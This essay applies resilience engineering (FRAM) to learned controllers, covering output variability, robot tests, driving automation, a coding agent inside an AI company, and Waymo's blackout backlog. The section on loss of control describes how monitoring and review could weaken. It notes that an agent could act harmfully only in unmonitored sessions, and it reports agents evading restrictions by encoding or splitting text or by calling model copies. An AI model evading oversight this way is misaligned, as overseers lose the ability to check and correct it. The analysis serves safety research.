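| **Fixed trained controller** | They know how it was made, but only partly what its rule does | No for its parameters, sometimes for its behaviour | Yes, until someone replaces it |
| **Controller that keeps updating** | The same, and what they learn may go out of date | The same | Only between updates |

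A fixed controller is nearly the reverse of a nuclear plant outage, where people mostly understand the jobs but the jobs keep changing.

A controller can stay the same and still be intractable for someone who wants to know in advance what it will do in every situation. Hollnagel considered stability the most important condition for tractability, because a slow description does no harm if the system doesn't change before the description is finished. But language models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) calculates that with 50,000 tokens to choose from at each step, there are nearly 10⁹⁴ possible passages of 20 tokens. No analyst could work through them all, however long the model stayed the same.

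A learned controller may be quite tractable for narrower purposes, such as estimating how often it succeeds under standard conditions, which might be all a manager wants to know. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned systems that control physical equipment, 20 successes in 20 trials show only that the true success rate is probably at least 83%. Distinguishing a success rate of 60% from one of 70% takes about 356 trials of each controller. At five minutes a trial, that is about 30 hours per controller, which is manageable if the controller stays the same for a year but impossible if it changes every night.

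Some controllers do keep changing. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes a home heating and cooling controller that kept learning while it ran and cut energy use by about 21%. Its developers recommend discarding data from moments when the equipment did something other than what the controller had chosen, because the controller would otherwise learn from actions that never happened. To predict how such a controller will behave next month, an analyst would need to know what data it will receive by then and which of that data will be faulty.

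Testing a controller can also help change it. In *CLIFT* (2026), developers retrained a humanoid robot's controller in cycles. In each cycle they ran it 100 times per task under fixed conditions, then used those runs to train the next version. The results therefore describe a controller that the developers are about to replace. If the runs were independent, 100 per version would also detect an increase in success rate from 60% to 70% only about a third of the time.

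### Four sources of variation

Even a controller that holds still may behave differently on two occasions that look the same. Developers can also change it deliberately. These are the main sources of variation:

| Source | What differs | How to remove the difference |
|---|---|---|
| **Random sampling** | The random numbers that select each output | Reuse the same random numbers |
| **Computing conditions** | How the server groups and stores its calculations | Always calculate in the same way, which is slower |
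| **Small changes in input** | Wording, lighting, camera position and so on | Standardise the conditions, where possible |
| **Retraining or replacement** | The rule itself | Keep the old version |

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software usually picks one at random, favouring the likelier ones. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how this randomness affects agents, which are models that take a series of actions with software tools. They ran three models ten times on each of 500 programming tasks, using two sets of supporting software and two sampling settings.

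One of the models, DeepSWE-preview, solved an average of 34.4% of the tasks, with a standard deviation of only 1.5 percentage points between runs. Its results on individual tasks were less consistent. In five attempts, the agent would solve 15.5% of the tasks every time and 52.9% at least once, so for about 37% of the tasks the result depended on the attempt.

At a setting called temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely token, but Bjarnason and colleagues still found standard deviations of up to 1.8 points. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces such differences mainly to how busy the server is. A server processes many users' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order in which it adds numbers. Computers round their results, so a different order can give a different sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as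 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.

The lab sent a model the same request for a passage about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0, and got 80 different passages. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct, so this is a good example of performance varying when nothing has gone wrong. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), these computing effects are negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1, but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8.

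Small differences can grow when an agent acts on its own output, because a changed token may lead to a different action and so a different next observation. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports experiments on a common feature that lets a server reuse earlier calculations. Switching it on changed what an agent did in 37.4% of episodes when the model's parameters had 16 bits of precision, and in 82.5% when they had four. An episode took about ten requests, so if the requests were independent, the chance of a change at each one would be 5% or 16%, respectively. When the experimenters restored the server's stored state, each run repeated exactly. In a related test on school mathematics, some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no detectable effect on overall accuracy.

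Operators could remove much of this variation, but their systems would run more slowly. In one example in *LLM-42* (2026), a single user's demand for repeatable output would cut a server's total throughput by 56%. Thinking Machines Lab's repeatable version took 42 seconds to do a job that normally takes 26. Most operators accept the variation, and in doing so they make an efficiency–thoroughness trade-off that shows up in the machine's behaviour.

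Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested consistency across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each model five times on every task and scored its consistency as the average of

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs in which the agent solved the task. A task that it solves every time, or never, scores 1, while a task that it solves three times in five scores 0.04. Consistency was low for all the models and had improved little from one generation to the next. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of action on each run but in a different order.

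A model can perform consistently, and so be easy to predict, but still perform badly. On an expense-claim task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), one model scored 0.10 out of 1 on all three runs.

### Changed conditions and changed controllers

The performance of controllers of physical equipment seems to vary more when inputs change than when the same conditions are repeated. The robot controller in *PINT* (2026) averaged 98.0% on a standard set of simulated tasks and 79.5% on a version with disturbed conditions. Three evaluations on the standard set differed by no more than 0.4 points, but this is weaker evidence of consistency than it seems, because averages over thousands of runs vary little even when individual runs vary a lot. If a controller had a 50% chance of success on each run, its average over 5,000 runs would have a standard deviation of only 0.7 points.

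The size of the effect depends on what changes. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), which compares six robot models, altered lighting did little harm, but success averaged only 58% after changes to the camera's viewpoint and 60% after changes to the robot. In *RobustVLA*'s (2025) tests on real robots, replacing "put the cup next to the plate" with a politer paraphrase made a standard controller confuse the objects or misjudge the position. Shadows sometimes made the robot arm descend straight towards the table.

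Rabanser and colleagues found a similar oddity in office and research tasks. Most models performed well when a tool failed or returned its data in a different format, but many did worse when someone reworded the instructions. A human assistant would probably have more trouble with the broken tool.

Researchers have to work hard to hold a robot's inputs constant. For its physical tests, *RoboDojo* (2026) fixes the positions of the arms, cameras and lights, and an operator lines up the objects with a transparent image of the intended layout before every trial. A factory or hospital is unlikely to control conditions this closely throughout the day.

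Retraining can change performance by much more than repetition does, and the effect depends on the settings. DeepSWE-preview is Qwen3-32B with further training in programming. In the software used for that training, with the recommended sampling settings, it solved 34.4% of tasks, compared with 23.9% for the original. At temperature 0, it did worse than the original, solving 19.2% against 22.3%. A manager who tested the new version under only one setting could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

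Replacing one model with another carries a similar risk. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, the model with the best average score under normal conditions fell to 73.9% when conditions changed, while a model that had scored lower under normal conditions achieved 85.3%. An operator who chose a replacement by its score under normal conditions might get equipment that works better on most days but worse when a camera has moved.

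### Variation without adjustment

A learned controller's performance varies in timing and precision, whether or not anything goes wrong. But Hollnagel considered human variability useful because people vary their work for a reason. A nurse may shorten a check because another patient needs attention, but when server load changes which token the controller outputs, the change has nothing to do with the task.

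Random variation can still be useful. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues that varied output is part of what makes language models capable, and that forcing them to give the same output every time does harm. One of Bjarnason and colleagues' results supports this. With the simpler of the two sets of software, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks with random sampling and 20.4% at temperature 0. Another model, Devstral-2, showed no significant difference, so the benefit isn't general. Repeated attempts help even more, but only if someone can test the results and discard the bad ones. A programmer can do that with code, but a robot can't discard an action with irreversible effects, such as dropping a glass.

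Responses to the input are closer to human adjustment. The heat pump controller opened the valves differently because the rooms differed. GPT-6 Astra could change its plan when a gripper missed, and letting it remember every earlier image in an episode helped raise its score from 29.7 to 34.7. But learned controllers don't all respond this way. A person who failed to pick up a cup would not normally go on to put it down, but the developers in *CLIFT* watched another robot controller, π0.5, carry on with its motion whether or not the previous step had worked.

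We therefore have to test whether each learned controller adjusts, by interrupting its work and watching what it does next. Measuring how much its output varies won't show this, since the output may vary a great deal without the controller adjusting to anything.

### Effort settings and cost penalties

Some models have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much they work out before acting. It resembles Hollnagel's division between preparing and doing, and Wang and colleagues measured its effect on the robot tasks:

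| Effort | Overall score | Score on precision tasks | Cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | 33.3 | 5.3 | $4.49 |
| **Medium** | 38.0 | 25.0 | $4.94 |
| **High** | 37.4 | 17.2 | $5.16 |

Moving from low to medium effort raised the score and cost 10% more. Moving to high effort did not improve the overall score. The differences between groups of tasks may be partly chance, since the test had only 111 episodes. Better information improved the score more than extra reasoning did. When the researchers gave the model depth estimates, let it calculate positions in code and removed the limit on its number of decisions, the score reached 50.3, at a cost of $12.53.

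The setting fits Hollnagel's exception for trade-offs that designers build in, because a person chooses the level. The model's behavior within that level fits less well. Rabanser and colleagues found that many agents took more actions on harder tasks, and that their use of resources varied widely between runs of the same task. The computation is still an algorithm, but no programmer wrote a rule for how much effort to put into each task. The model acquired that trade-off in training, much as people acquire rules of thumb from experience.

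Wang and colleagues also let the model choose how long to move before looking again, which is a small efficiency–thoroughness decision. This worked no better than a fixed limit of 0.8 seconds. The model's overall score was almost the same, at 37.9, but its score on the precision tasks fell from 25.0 to 14.4.

Developers can also penalize effort during training. Suppose they reward a controller with 1 point for each job done and deduct 0.001 for each step. A check takes ten steps and catches a fault that affects one job in 500. The check loses 0.01 points per job and gains 0.002, so training will tend to remove it. If the developers deduct 100 points for every fault that gets through, the check gains about 0.2 points per job, and training will tend to keep it. But if they train the controller on only 1,000 jobs, there is a 14% chance that the fault will never occur and the check will gain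 nothing.

This is much like the worker who learns to skip a check because nothing bad has happened yet. However, not every gain in efficiency reduces thoroughness. *PolicyTrim* (2026) describes a method of training robot controllers to act more efficiently. In a simulation with blurred camera images, the trained controller needed 40% fewer steps than the original, and the success rate rose from 79.6% to 88.4%. Presumably many of the original's steps were wasted movement, so removing them did not make the controller less thorough.

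A controller's adjustments differ from a person's in other ways. A controller can match its checks to the risk, as the intensive care nurses did, only if its training or instructions distinguish the dangerous cases, because whoever set its rewards decided how much each mistake matters. Agents can also be poor at recognising when a job has gone wrong. Rabanser and colleagues asked them to rate their confidence after each task, and found that on one of the two sets of tasks, the ratings had become no better at separating successes from failures over two years. A controller that can't tell when a job has gone wrong can't choose which checks to skip as a skilled worker does.

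### Human drivers and automation

Grabbe, Gales and colleagues (2021) compared people with machines in Hollnagel's terms in *Functional Resonance Analysis in an Overtaking Situation in Road Traffic*. They built the FRAM model of overtaking on a country road that the Munich researchers later tested with 40 drivers. They started from an existing analysis of driving tasks, then watched ten people in a driving simulator and interviewed them. The participants explained aloud what they were doing, and the researchers stopped the simulation at five points to ask them what they would do next. Seven human factors experts reviewed the result.

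The model has the same functions whether a person or an automated system is driving. Only the variability differs, and the researchers obtained it in different ways:

| | Human drivers | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| **Source** | 30 people in the simulator and 30 in interviews | 12 experts, six for each half of the functions |
| **What they provided** | How often each function is early, late, imprecise and so on | The single most likely timing and precision |
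| **Meaning of "50% too late"** | Drivers are late half the time | Half the experts expect the automation to be late |

In the simulator, the researchers could measure actions such as staying in lane, but even with eye tracking they could not measure most of what drivers perceived or decided. For those functions, they relied on drivers' self-reports. They had no public data on the automation that was detailed enough to use.

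They then turned the ratings into scores. For timing, "on time" scores 1, "too early" 2, "too late" 4 and "not at all" 5. For precision, "precise" scores 1, "acceptable" 3 and "imprecise" 5. They averaged each set of scores and combined the averages much as Patriarca and colleagues had done for runway incursions. They also gave more weight to functions with many or important connections, using weights they chose themselves.

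By this measure, 25 of the automation's functions were highly variable, compared with five of the human drivers'. The automation's total variability was also higher, mainly because of the stage in which the car follows the vehicle in front and looks for a chance to overtake. It was slightly lower in some other stages. The drivers' riskiest functions mostly involved actions, such as keeping a safe distance, while the automation's mostly involved perception and judgement, such as observing oncoming traffic.

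Grabbe and colleagues therefore recommended collaboration over full automation, at least until full automation is reliable. The person would decide whether to overtake and do most of the passing, while the automation would do most of the pulling out and merging back. The two would share 12% of the functions. The researchers recognised that drivers might find this detailed division confusing, and that people change their behaviour when the machine changes. Drivers with better brakes, for example, may drive faster.

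A basic weakness of the comparison is that it counts disagreement among experts as variability in the machine. If three of six experts choose "on time" and three choose "too late", the automation gets a timing score of 2.5, although it may always be on time. The scores also mix variability with poor performance. A system that is always late by the same amount scores 4, while a driver who is late half the time and on time otherwise scores 2.5. The system scores higher because it is late more often, although only the driver's timing varies.

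The experts were also rating automated driving in general rather than a particular controller, learned or otherwise. They based their ratings on the technology of 2021 and what they expected soon afterwards. The weighting by connections depends on the links in the model, and these links did no better than chance in the basic setting when the Munich researchers tested them.

These doubts matter most for the decision to overtake. According to figures that Grabbe and colleagues cite, overtaking despite oncoming traffic is the leading cause of fatal overtaking accidents on country roads, at 42%. Their plan still leaves this decision to the driver, because the experts expected the automation to judge oncoming traffic even less reliably. Researchers could now check that expectation by testing a particular automated system in the same simulator runs as the human drivers and scoring it by the same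 definitions. If the system was fixed, they could also replay a run exactly and separate the variation caused by the traffic from that caused by the controller.

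## What happens when learned controllers work with people and with one another?

Companies seldom run a learned controller by itself. People give it tasks and check its work, and many copies may run at once, so variation in one place can affect everything else. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) used FRAM to look for such effects in an AI company whose programmers work with a coding agent.

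### A coding agent inside an AI company

Carlucci and colleagues were worried about loss of control, meaning that people could no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or stop an agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They described a generic company based on new regulations, research on controlling AI agents, and documents by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They used two control-based methods related to STAMP to look for gaps in the company's intended safeguards, and FRAM to ask whether safeguards that worked as intended could still weaken through ordinary use.

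Their model has six functions:

| Function | Who or what performs it | How the output varies |
|---|---|---|
| **Develop software with the agent** | Developer | Instructions may be precise or vague, and the developer may approve the agent's actions without reading them |
| **Write and run code** | AI agent | The code may be sound or subtly insecure, and the agent's explanation accurate or misleading |
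| **Add changes to the shared code** | Automated tests, an AI reviewer and a human reviewer | The human review may be careful or cursory |
| **Monitor the agent** | An AI monitor and human analysts | They may miss unfamiliar behaviour or report it late |
| **Provide computers and networks** | Platform engineers | Stable, by assumption |
| **Set policies and permissions** | Safety team and managers | Stable during one task, but not over months |

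Most of this variation combines when a reviewer decides whether to accept a change. The reviewer sees the agent's code and explanation, knows that the developer has endorsed them, and follows the company's review policy. Ideally the reviewer would also have the monitor's risk score, but Anthropic and OpenAI both monitor sessions after they end, and OpenAI reports a delay of about 30 minutes. If a reviewer accepts a change after 20 minutes, the score arrives too late to affect the decision.

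### Four ways the safeguards could weaken

First, the safeguards could weaken together. Managers grant exceptions to permissions, analysts delete alerts that have never caught anything, and the agent produces more code for the same reviewers. If the reviewers have ten hours a week for the agent's changes, they can spend 30 minutes on each of 20 changes, but only ten minutes on each of 60. Each adjustment is reasonable by itself, but they all respond to the same pressure to get more done and all reduce control. Similarly, the busy night delayed every step before surgery.

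A second danger is that when the company replaces the model, the agent's behaviour changes at once, while the analysts' alerts are still tuned to the old model.

The third is a feedback loop. The agent reads the company's code before adding to it, and its additions include tests and documentation. Over time, the agent writes more of the material that people and programs use to judge new code. If it habitually leaves out a certain security check, the omission starts to look normal, and its tests won't catch it.

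Finally, the agent's explanation may anchor the reviewer, who reads it before or alongside the code. The reviewer then tends to confirm that the code does what the explanation describes, instead of independently working out what the code does. Carlucci and colleagues think this can happen even to a careful reviewer with plenty of time.

All four are plausible, but some are better examples of functional resonance than others. The loosening of safeguards fits Hollnagel's idea well, because several small adjustments combine. The growing share of agent-written code resembles the feedback on the Millennium Bridge. A model that outruns its monitoring is a simpler case, since it involves only one abrupt change and one safeguard that nobody updated. Anchoring involves a single link between the agent and the reviewer. Leveson could describe these last two as inadequate control without mentioning resonance.

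Carlucci and colleagues also report, to their credit, two ideas they discarded. In one, the agent leaked data through the side effects of its normal work, which they judged unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed. The other turned out to be ordinary software quality management.

### What the study could not establish

FRAM is meant to describe work-as-done, but Carlucci and colleagues had only public documents, which mostly describe work-as-imagined. They did not confirm that any of the four patterns occurs in practice and declined to rank them by likelihood or severity. They used a language model to suggest links and candidate patterns, and warned that this may have skewed which ones they considered. The patterns are therefore hypotheses for a company to check against its own records.

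Carlucci and colleagues left reviewers' time out of the detailed model because they treated it as always available. This simplification matters because their account of loosening safeguards depends on reviewers having too little time.

They also had to override FRAM's usual assumption that technology varies little. In their view, an AI agent's output varies as often and as widely as a person's, but at machine speed and without the accountability and situational awareness that restrain people. They suggested extending the method to cover functions performed by neither humans nor conventional technology. This departs only mildly from FRAM, because Hollnagel offered the assumption as a default.

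FRAM also assumes that variation comes from people and systems doing their best in imperfect conditions, so it doesn't cover an agent that deliberately adapts to get past its safeguards. This assumption is harder to drop. Suppose monitoring covers 99.9% of an agent's sessions, which is about what OpenAI reports for its internal coding agents. A harmful action that happens at random will fall in an unmonitored session one time in 1,000. An agent that was trying to avoid detection, and could tell which sessions were unmonitored, could take every harmful action in those sessions.

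None of the four patterns requires such an agent, but the possibility isn't remote. Carlucci and colleagues' sources describe coding agents that got around restrictions by encoding text, splitting it into pieces or calling other copies of the same model. Some of these agents may only have been trying to finish a task, but an analyst who recorded their actions as "imprecise output" would still underestimate how often a safeguard could fail.

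### Waymo's cars in a blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes, however, a car requests confirmation from a remote assistant, who can advise it but doesn't drive it, and waits for the answer.

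This usually takes little time. During the blackout, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog. Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account in a filing to California's utilities regulator. The city's side is in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Together they give this sequence:

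| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| **Noon** | Signals begin to fail, but Waymo's cars have no notable trouble, by the company's account |
| **2:20 pm** | Firefighters arriving at the substation find a Waymo car in the way and have to move it |
| **About 3 pm** | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power; emergency dispatchers begin calling its hotline |
| **About 5 pm** | Requests for confirmation far exceed the usual number, and answers slow down |
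| **5:14 pm** | An ambulance sets out, and a stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| **5:55 pm** | Waymo suspends its service |
| **6 to 8 pm** | The city receives more reports of problems than at any other time that day |

Waymo admits that the cautious requests piled up and that cars waiting for answers blocked streets. The city's records independently confirm the blockages. They list 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, stopped Waymo cars blocked public transit vehicles. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold.

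It is less clear how much of the disruption the requests caused. Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help, and over 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo says that some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion, but it did not publish the number of requests or how long each car waited. The surge at 5 pm also came too late to explain the car at the substation at 2:20 pm, or the calls dispatchers began making at about 3 pm.

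Outside experts at first suspected that the blackout had disrupted the cellular network and cut the cars off from the assistants, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). In its filing, Waymo instead attributes the delays to the volume of requests. That explanation fits the timing better, because the cars had already been driving through the blackout for hours.

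### Ordinary variability or too little capacity?

A simple example shows how quickly such a backlog can grow. Suppose 20 assistants each take an average of one minute to answer a request:

| Requests per minute | Result |
|---|---|
| **8** | Almost no waiting |
| **18** | An average wait of about 17 seconds |
| **22** | After half an hour, 60 requests are waiting, and a new one takes 3 minutes to reach an assistant |
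| **32** | After half an hour, 360 requests are waiting, and a new one takes 18 minutes |

Increasing the load from 8 requests a minute to 18 makes little difference, but at 22 the assistants can no longer catch up. A manager who judged the system by its performance in smaller outages would see little sign of this.

Someone who favours Hollnagel's account could point out that no car had to malfunction. Each request was a sensible precaution. Waymo had introduced the confirmations early in its deployment, when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller outages. The Voice of San Francisco reported two other ordinary judgements from a city hearing in March 2026. Waymo did not stop immediately because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations, and the utility's estimates of when power would return were too optimistic.

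Others blamed poor planning. Missy Cummings, a former federal safety adviser, told Axios that "California loses power all the time." Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure", in which too many cars needed help at once. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble started.

The capacity explanation is stronger. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars. If staffing was similar in December, there were about 12 cars in the blackout area for every assistant, even if all the assistants were free to help there. In an earlier emergency, in June 2025, the city's dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to Waymo's hotline and got no effective response until the mayor sent a text message. The cars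 don't use that hotline, but the episode had already shown that Waymo's human support could fall behind.

The law professor Bryant Walker Smith and a colleague had already called for emergency plans that accounted for remote assistants being overwhelmed, so this explanation doesn't depend on hindsight.

The blackout also fits Hollnagel's definition of functional resonance poorly. One large event increased the demand on a single function that served the whole fleet, whereas functional resonance involves small variations in several functions that happen to coincide. Perrow's list of structural features covers the blackout well, since it includes a component that serves several others.

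Hollnagel's account does help explain why the weakness went unnoticed, and feedback may have made the jams worse. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith observed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so an assistant might have to free one car before another could move. He speculated that poor management of the queue could cause longer delays than a shortage of assistants alone. If stopped cars also caused congestion that led other cars to request help, the variations would have amplified one another. Waymo hasn't published the data that would show whether this happened.

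### When copies vary together

The cars' requests also rose together because every car followed the same rule about when to ask. Suppose each of 800 cars has a 1% chance of requesting help in any given minute, which averages eight requests a minute. If the requests are independent, more than 20 will arrive in the same minute only about once in eight days, and 20 assistants will soon catch up. But if a blackout raises every car's chance to 4%, the average rises to 32 a minute and stays high until the power returns or enough cars are stuck waiting.

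Human drivers would face the same dark signals, but some are more cautious than others, and none has to wait for a shared office to answer. Random differences between copies of a controller tend to average out across a large fleet, but the effects of a change in conditions that affects every copy do not.

Copies of a controller can also fail together. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped on the streets of Wuhan. Gioino (2026) reported that some passengers were trapped for up to two hours. Police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The outage is good evidence that a fault can stop many cars at once, but not that ordinary variations combined to cause it.

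For coding agents, the same idea is still an inference. Carlucci and colleagues suggested that an AI reviewer or monitor may share blind spots with the agent it checks, since all are language models, but they did not measure how often the models miss the same faults. If the models do share blind spots, adding another AI reviewer would help less than we would expect from its individual test results.

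The evidence that slack in human review matters is stronger for self-driving cars than for code. Waymo's delays grew when requests came in faster than people could answer them. But nobody outside the company can tell how much slack it normally has. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that seven self-driving companies answered a US senator's questions about their remote staff, but none disclosed how often those staff help the cars. Code reviewers may become less careful as an agent produces more code, but Carlucci and colleagues had no data on this.

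The blackout also supports the claim that tests of single components can miss combined effects. A test of one car at one dark intersection would probably have gone well, as thousands of real crossings did. The fleet still blocked streets because many cars sent requests at once, which a test of one car could not have shown. Waymo could have tested for this by simulating hundreds of simultaneous requests, and Koopman recommended mock disaster drills with city officials.

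### Monitoring, slack and limits

Operators can respond in several ways, and each has a different weakness:

| Measure | For a robotaxi fleet | For a coding agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Monitoring** | Alert managers when requests surge | Track the time spent on each review and the age of exceptions to permissions | Someone still has to act in time |
| **Damping** | Tell cars about a blackout so that they need less help | Have reviewers read the code before the explanation | Someone has to foresee the problem |
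| **Slack** | Employ more assistants, or have cars wait at the kerb | Employ more reviewers, or hold changes until the monitor has reported | It costs time or money on ordinary days |
| **Limits** | Run fewer cars, or none in a storm | Restrict a new model until analysts have retuned the monitoring | People lose some of the controller's benefits |

Waymo has adopted the first two. It now has an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also tell its cars about a regional outage, after which they "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", according to a Waymo director quoted in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026).

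In the example with 20 assistants, halving the requests from 32 a minute to 16 would end the backlog without new staff. But this is an efficiency–thoroughness trade-off, because it removes a human check. Whether it is safe depends on how often an assistant would have told a car to wait.

Monitoring is especially important when safeguards weaken slowly. Carlucci and colleagues recommended that AI companies record how much of the agents' work they monitor, how long staff take to respond to an alert, and how the number of proposed changes compares with reviewers' capacity. They also suggested checking samples of completed reviews. A company could publish summaries and give the full figures to an auditor in confidence, so that attackers don't learn where the gaps are. The company could see from these figures that its safeguards were weakening, but managers would still have to slow the work down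 or hire more reviewers.

Slack is more expensive but requires less foresight. To handle 32 requests a minute, the company in the example would need at least 33 assistants, who would be idle about three quarters of the time on a normal day. According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), Waymo told the March hearing that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but could not say how many people it had added.

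It would be cheaper to add slack by having cars wait somewhere harmless. Smith distinguishes a car that keeps moving safely or reaches a safe condition while it waits for help from one that pauses in a lane of traffic. If every waiting car could first pull over, a long queue for help would inconvenience passengers without blocking ambulances. This would loosen the coupling between the assistants' office and the street, the kind of redesign Perrow recommended.

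Operators can impose limits with even less knowledge of what might go wrong, provided they act early. The city received most of its reports after Waymo had suspended service, because stopping new rides doesn't clear stuck cars from the road. In November 2026, Waymo paused rides in the San Francisco Bay Area before forecast storms arrived (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026). Pausing early works for storms, but a substation fire gives no warning.

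A permanent limit on the number of cars would help in both cases. San Francisco asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with the size of a company's fleet. CDLLife, a trucking news site, reports that new California rules let the state restrict fleet size, location and speed when public safety requires it. But a permanent limit would mean that fewer people could use a service that may be safer than human driving on most days.

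AI companies may find it harder to impose limits on their own agents. Carlucci and colleagues found that the published safety frameworks name an official who can allow a model's early use inside the company before a full audit, but no one who can cut that use back. Someone may have that authority without appearing in public documents. If not, the company could have excellent monitoring but no one with clear authority to act on the results.

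The best mix of measures depends on how well the operator understands the danger. Now that Waymo knows requests surge at dark signals, reducing them is probably cheaper than paying a large reserve of assistants. But that remedy addresses only one trigger. KQED reported that city officials were questioning Waymo about another traffic breakdown on 4 July 2026, months after it had made these changes. Slack and limits protect better against combinations of conditions that nobody has identified.
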